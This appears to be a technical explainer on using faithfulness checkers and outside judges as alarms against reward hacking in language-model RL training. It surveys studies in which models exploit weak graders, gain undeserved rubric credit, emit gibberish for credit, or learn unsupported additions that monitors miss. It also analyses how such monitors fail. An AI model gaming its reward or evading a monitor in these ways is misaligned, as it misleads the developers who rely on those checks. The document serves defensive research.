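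*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Nie and colleagues' method of the same name, uses the step checker differently. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the checker determines which steps it applies to. If an answer scores above average, training makes only its supported steps more likely, and if it scores below average, training makes only its unsupported steps less likely. A supported but useless step therefore becomes more likely only when the answer scores above average.

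The answer reward also has to keep the model from guessing or refusing everything. Its values depend on how often the starting model is right and wrong. If that model gets 60% of answers right and 16% wrong, a correct answer earns +0.16, a wrong one −0.60, and an unnecessary refusal nothing. Refusing counts as correct when a necessary document is missing. On a question the passages can answer, attempting an answer therefore raises the expected reward only if the model has at least a 79% chance of being right. *KnowRL* has a lower threshold of two thirds, but it gives a point for declining, while a needless refusal here earns nothing.

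During training on Qwen2.5-7B, the new method raised the share of reasoning steps supported by the evidence from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. Averaged over three test sets, the model trained with the new method answered 82.4% of questions correctly and 7.3% wrongly, compared with 82.8% and 14.4% for GRPO. Adding the step checker to GRPO without the new answer reward cut wrong answers only to 12.0% and lowered correct ones to 77.8%.

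Gui and colleagues relied on datasets that label which documents each question depends on. To train on a company's own files, a developer would first have to produce such labels.

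## Using a faithfulness metric as an alarm during training

A developer can also keep a faithfulness metric out of the reward and use it only to monitor training, as a *held-out metric*. A *tripwire* is a held-out metric with a threshold fixed in advance, and crossing the threshold triggers a halt or a human review. Because the tripwire score isn't part of the reward, training doesn't directly push the generator to improve that score by copying or refusing. The generator can still drift toward additions that the metric misses, if the grader rewards them.

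No published study seems to have tested a source-based metric as an alarm during training. The argument for using one relies on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of alarm, mostly in tasks without a source document.

### Setting up the tripwire

For a model that writes summaries, the procedure could look like this:

1. Set aside a few hundred sources that never appear in training. Use the same prompts and sampling settings at every checkpoint.
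2. Choose a checker that plays no part in the reward and comes from a different model family than the grader. Have people label some of the starting model's sentences, to find out how many unsupported ones the checker catches and how many supported ones it wrongly flags.
3. Run the starting model on the prompts, several times each, to get a baseline.
4. Before training begins, write down the threshold and what will happen if a checkpoint crosses it.
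5. At each checkpoint, run the generator on the same prompts and compare the results with the baseline.
6. Have people read some of the flagged sentences against their sources, along with a random sample of unflagged ones.

With fixed prompts, a change in the score can't come from a change in the documents. Setting the threshold early matters because people can easily dismiss a bad reading as noise once a run has cost a lot of money and the reward is still rising.

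*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for using an outside checker. A developer could log every prompt, response, grader verdict, probability and gradient and still be unable to tell from the log alone which responses are correct, because the same log is compatible with different sets of correct responses. A monitor that uses only the log therefore cannot identify the hacks. A checker that compares outputs with their sources supplies some of the missing information, though it also makes mistakes.

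### What to count

The main quantity is the number of unsupported claims among those the model wrote in its own words, both per output and as a share of those claims. The developer needs both figures because outputs often get longer during training.

Suppose a model writes ten-sentence summaries before training and twenty-sentence summaries after it, and 5% of its sentences are unsupported in both cases. The rate per sentence stays the same, but the average number of unsupported sentences per summary doubles from 0.5 to 1. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became 4.1 times as long when the model trained with the weaker of two graders. At a constant error rate, the added length alone would roughly quadruple the errors per answer.

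Counting flags per output has the opposite problem, because longer outputs also collect more false alarms. If a checker catches 70% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, the ten-sentence summaries average 1.3 flags and the twenty-sentence ones 2.6. But if all ten extra sentences had been supported, the average would still have risen to 2.3. A developer who knows the checker's two rates can correct for this:

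estimated additions = (flags − 0.1 × sentences) / (0.7 − 0.1).

This gives the true values of 0.5 additions per summary before training, 1.0 in the first case, and 0.5 in the second. The correction works only while the checker's rates stay the same.

A fall in the number of additions isn't necessarily good news, as the models that Pham and colleagues trained on a faithfulness reward showed by copying, refusing and writing empty sentences. The developer should therefore track those behaviours too, and read the measurements together:

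| Additions per claim | Additions per output | Other changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Little change | The model invents more |
| Flat | Up | Length up | The model writes more, with the same care |
| Down | Down | Copy share up | The model quotes instead of writing |
| Down | Down | Vacuous sentences or refusals up | The model says less |

Copied sentences need a separate check, because the model can attach additions to them.

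### When the checker misses the new additions

The table below uses the same illustrative checker. In the third row, training has favoured additions that the checker tends to miss, so its catch rate has fallen to 30%. In the fourth, the model has started to paraphrase more freely, which increases the number of false alarms but not the number of additions.

| | Truly unsupported | Flagged | Flags that are correct | Unsupported among unflagged |
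|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 13.0% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Additions double | 10% | 16.0% | 44% | 3.6% |
| Additions double, catch rate falls to 30% | 10% | 12.0% | 25% | 8.0% |
| More paraphrase, false alarms rise to 14% | 5% | 16.8% | 21% | 1.8% |

When additions double and the checker's catch rate stays the same, the share of sentences flagged rises from 13% to 16%. With 2,000 independent sentences per checkpoint, this increase is about 2.7 standard errors, so a developer would probably notice it.

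In the third row, additions have doubled but flags have fallen. The formula above would be even more misleading, since it would give an estimated true rate of 3.3%, down from 5%. Reading only the flagged sentences wouldn't reveal the increase either, because about a quarter of the flags are correct, almost the same share as before training.

The problem is visible in the unflagged sentences. A reader who checks 200 of them would find about 3 additions from the starting model and about 16 from the trained one. Step 6 is therefore the most important step, and probably the one developers will be most tempted to skip, because reading sentences the checker has passed feels like a waste of time.

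### How much data the alarm needs

The figure of 2.7 standard errors is optimistic because sentences from one summary are not independent. A model that misreads a source may make several related errors. If each summary has m sentences and the correlation between the checker's verdicts on two of them is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 200 summaries of ten sentences with ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the same rise is only about 2.0 standard errors. Adding sources helps more than collecting longer outputs from the same sources. Using the same sources at every checkpoint also helps, because part of the variation between easy and hard documents cancels out.

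A practical way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole prompts, with all their sentences, and recompute the result many times. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with 300 prompts and 1,000 repetitions. They note that this captures variation between prompts but not between training runs, and they trained each configuration only once.

Repeated testing causes false alarms. With a threshold of two standard errors, a single checkpoint has about a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 checkpoints with independent errors, the chance of at least one is 37%. In practice it would be lower, because every checkpoint uses the same baseline and the errors would be partly shared. Raising the threshold to three standard errors reduces the 37% to about 3%, but with 2,000 independent sentences, a true doubling would then trigger the alarm at any given checkpoint less than half the time. With 8,000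 sentences, it would do so about 99% of the time. Generating and checking a few thousand more sentences takes little compute compared with training, so a larger sample is the better solution.

### Separate judges during training

The best evidence that an outside judge can expose a hack comes from the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. They studied graders that credit responses for criteria they don't meet. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models graded the same responses by the same rubrics as the training grader. The panel's grades did not affect the reward.

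Their *exploitation rate* is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members mark the response as failing it. If a model gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

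| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker grader, about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved, according to the panel. This was not visible in the reward, which kept rising. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed much the same rise as the main 7-billion-parameter model.

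The rise in the rate is more informative than its level. Some of the "newly earned" credit may come from random sampling, which can change a response's credit from one checkpoint to the next, rather than from learning. On the other hand, the panel had to agree unanimously that credit was undeserved, so the rate misses any undeserved credit that even one judge would also have given.

A separate benchmark, HealthBench, supports the panel. The model trained with the weaker grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in its table give 19%.) The model trained with the stronger grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

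A simpler version of the same check worked in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on problems with known answers. Fixed rules compared each response with the answer, and if they found no match, a small language model decided whether there was one. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 of the training questions. For about 450 steps, its scores stayed close to the training reward. Then the reward jumped, and GPT-4o's scores eventually fell steeply. The model had learned to get credit for a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or for long stretches of gibberish.

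Fine-tuning the small grader for this job raised its recall on a fixed test set from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Yet the model exploited the fine-tuned grader during training and didn't exploit the less accurate version without fine-tuning. A source checker's rank on a benchmark such as LLM-AggreFact may be equally poor evidence of how well it would resist exploitation when used as a reward.

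The mathematics result is encouraging about alarms in general, but it was an easy case. GPT-4o was given the correct answer, and its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with people's (a kappa of 0.93). An invented sentence about waiting times is much harder to spot than a brace given in place of a solution.

*EvalStop* (2026) treats deciding whether to stop a training run as a detection problem, using scores from a separate evaluation. In simulated workloads, 98% of the runs it flagged were hacking the reward, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. It has not yet been tried on records of real training.

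### Alarms without an outside judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the generator itself. Their *self-internalization gap* compares how the model writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. At each checkpoint:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
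2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives these responses with the rubric visible.
3. Compute it again for the same responses with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the first value from the second and average over all responses.

This gap is normally negative. The closer it gets to zero, the more the model's unprompted writing resembles what it would write if it knew the criteria. During training, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weaker grader, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The training reward peaked only at or near the end.

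In the medical runs with the weaker grader, stopping at the gap's best point gave a panel score within 0.13% of its peak for all three model sizes. Stopping at the highest training reward gave a score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the peak. The gap was therefore a good guide to when to stop, although ignoring it in these runs would have lowered the score only slightly.

This success is consistent with the argument in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, which rules out a guarantee but still allows a useful correlation. The gap worked because the model already wrote good answers when it could see the rubric, and kept doing so throughout training.

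It is much less promising as an alarm for additions. With the stronger grader, the gap kept improving to the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap tracks progress toward the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out. If the rubric rewards detail but doesn't require the source to support it, a model that invents more detail may appear to improve. One could replace the rubric with an instruction to add nothing to the source and measure the gap again, but nobody seems to have tried this.

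Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses inside the reward model instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers, s, and its training discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict preferences. The researchers record the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers for the starting model's responses. They then measure how far each later response lies from that cloud, using the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

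D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measure counts a deviation as larger if the starting model's responses varied little in that direction. If those responses follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a standard statistical test gives the probability that an ordinary response would lie so far out. The alarm, called MOP, is the share of responses for which this probability is below 1%. A model that hasn't changed should score about 1%.

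In tests where four language models were trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay much farther out than the others. But GPT-4 applied that label for excessive caution, off-target answers and wordy or repetitive text, not for unsupported additions.

MOP also never compares a response with a source. A summary with one plausible extra sentence may look normal to the reward model, especially if the reward model treats the sentence as useful detail. The survey by Wang and colleagues similarly points out that alarms based on overall drift detect that a model's outputs have changed, but not whether their meaning has changed for better or worse. MOP could still be a useful first alarm for a model that has begun to ramble, since it takes little compute.

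### Finding when a hack began

Testing an alarm properly requires runs in which the researchers know when the hack started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed built for this purpose, called CHERRL. It adds a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary model judge's score whenever a response contains a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The generator trains on the sum, while the unmodified judge's score stays available for comparison.

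The researchers date the start of a hack to the first step at which two smoothed signals are both above their thresholds. The signals are the average difference between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. The researchers repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance and take the most common step.

A small model trained with GRPO exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The hacks began between steps 68 and 478. They started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses, probably because ordinary training then made it more common. If unsupported additions follow this pattern, they could appear early, since they often come with detailed answers that are otherwise good. A developer should therefore start checking in the first few dozen steps. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward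 Hacking During RL* (2026) also found that hacking starts at different points in different runs.

The CHERRL paper then tested whether a language model agent could find the starting point from the log alone. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the feature appeared and narrowed down the step at which it spread.

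The best version was off from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. Of these, 82 came from the formatting run, where the hack spread gradually and different thresholds gave steps up to 142 apart. General coding agents had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step on its own missed three of the six hacks, and showing one of them the scores didn't help. Comparing checkpoints over time evidently matters, because a friendly closing line looks harmless until it appears in every response.

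The agent could search a log that already contained the later, hacked responses, so this tested whether it could date a hack after the fact. It doesn't show how soon the agent would have raised an alarm during the run. The main comparison also includes only runs with a hack, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

Researchers could use CHERRL's design to run the missing experiment on unsupported additions. They could train a summarizer with a bonus for plausible details that are absent from the source, then check whether a source-based alarm goes off, how late it goes off, and how often it goes off in runs without the bonus.

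### Turning detected patterns into penalties

Once an alarm has gone off, a developer can stop the run or change the reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate the second option. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent responses every five training steps and looks for bad habits in the ones that the reward model favours. It describes each habit as a penalty. A smaller model then checks every new response against the current list, and the reward becomes

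reward model score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply).

The method drops a penalty when the sampled responses no longer show the habit.

The researchers tested this on counselling replies and short stories. When a model trained on the reward model alone, its reward kept rising while its scores on a separate benchmark peaked and then fell. For counselling, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 on a six-point scale and averaged 3.39 late in training, compared with a late average of 3.84 with Dynalize. For stories, the late average was 56.0 out of 100 without penalties and 60.8 with them.

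The first penalty for counselling, written at step 5, is close to a rule against unsupported additions. It penalizes replies that tell clients what they have realized or achieved before they have said so. If the conversation is treated as the source, such a reply attributes something to the client that the source doesn't contain. The language model found this habit without being told to look for unsupported content. The habit became less common once it was penalized but never disappeared.

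The researchers also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the worse reply showed one of the discovered habits, retrained the reward model and trained a new generator against it. The new generator hacked it too, mostly in other ways, but one of its new habits was interpreting clients' experiences beyond what they had said, which resembles the first penalty from the original run. Correcting a reward model therefore doesn't remove the need for an alarm.

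A penalty is part of the reward, so the judge that applies it can no longer serve as an independent alarm. Baldo and colleagues kept the benchmarks out of training, and only for that reason could they tell that their method worked. The same model had written the penalties and scored the benchmark, which could have biased the scores in favour of Dynalize. But Dynalize's advantage was at least as large when two other models rescored the counselling conversations.

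### Errors that the grader and the checker share

The alarm is weakest when its checker accepts the same unsupported additions that the grader rewards. Both are usually language models trained on similar text, so they will often rate the same claims as plausible. In the worst case, the generator learns to make exactly the additions that neither flags, as in the third row of the table of illustrative rates.

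Mahmoud and colleagues found signs that graders share weaknesses. They sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly identical. They conclude that the mistakes reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics, not the quirks of one model. Both graders come from OpenAI, so the comparison is limited evidence about unrelated models. But the researchers acknowledge that their panel, which included models from three companies, may also share errors with the graders it was checking.

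Choosing a checker from another family is therefore sensible but not enough. It would be safer to combine checkers that work in different ways, such as a prompted language model, a small entailment model and a simple search for names and numbers that the source doesn't contain. Developers can also insert known additions into the latest outputs at each checkpoint and measure how many the checker catches. If that share drops from 70% to 50%, they should stop trusting the flag rate. This test only covers the kinds of addition they thought to insert, so people still have to check unflagged sentences against the source, and they need enough time to do it.

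### Choosing checkpoints by the alarm

Developers rarely release the last checkpoint automatically. If they pick the checkpoint with the fewest flags, the faithfulness metric influences which model they release, even though it was never part of the reward.

Some of the apparent improvement will be luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true flag rate of 16%, measured on 2,000 independent sentences each. The lowest reading will be about 14.5% on average, an improvement of 1.5 points from chance alone. That is half the difference in flag rate between a model with 5% unsupported sentences and one with 10%. Choosing the lowest reading also favours checkpoints whose additions the checker misses. The same thing happens more slowly when a team halts a run, adjusts the reward and tries again until the alarm no longer goes off.

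This pressure is far weaker than the pressure from training on the metric, which adjusts the model thousands of times. Acting on a monitor during training is riskier. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that the model's answers degenerated in some setups, and counts this as a way of hacking the monitor.

Testing on held-out data, the usual remedy in statistics, also works here. Developers can keep a second set of sources, preferably with a second checker, and use it only once, on the chosen checkpoint. They should also record how many checkpoints and restarts they compared, so that others can judge how much the selection may have inflated the result.

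### Changes that look like hacks

An alarm can also go off because the model has improved. A summarizer that learns to combine facts from several paragraphs may trigger more false alarms, since checkers often reject claims that depend on more than one passage. In the fourth row of the illustrative table, the flag rate rises to 16.8%, which is higher than when unsupported additions double.

Human review can usually tell whether flags rose because the model made more unsupported additions or because it paraphrased more. When additions double and the metric still catches the same share of them, the share of flags that reviewers confirm rises from 27% to 44%. When the model only paraphrases more, that share falls to 21%. An alarm should therefore trigger a review before anyone changes the reward, because automatically penalizing every rise in flags would push the model back toward copying.

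### True additions that users want

Some users will welcome a sentence of background, such as an explanation of what the Bundestag is, but a strict checker will flag it. If the developers wanted the model to supply more background, a rise in flags may mean training has worked.

Developers have to decide before training which unsupported additions to allow, because if they write the rule after the alarm goes off, they will tend to excuse whatever the model has learned to do. If they allow background that reviewers can confirm from a reliable reference, the reviewers need at least two labels, one for additions they could confirm and one for those they couldn't.

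Even a service that allows added background should track the total number of unsupported additions. A grader that doesn't check facts rewards false details as much as true ones, so a model that learns to add more true details will probably add more false ones too.
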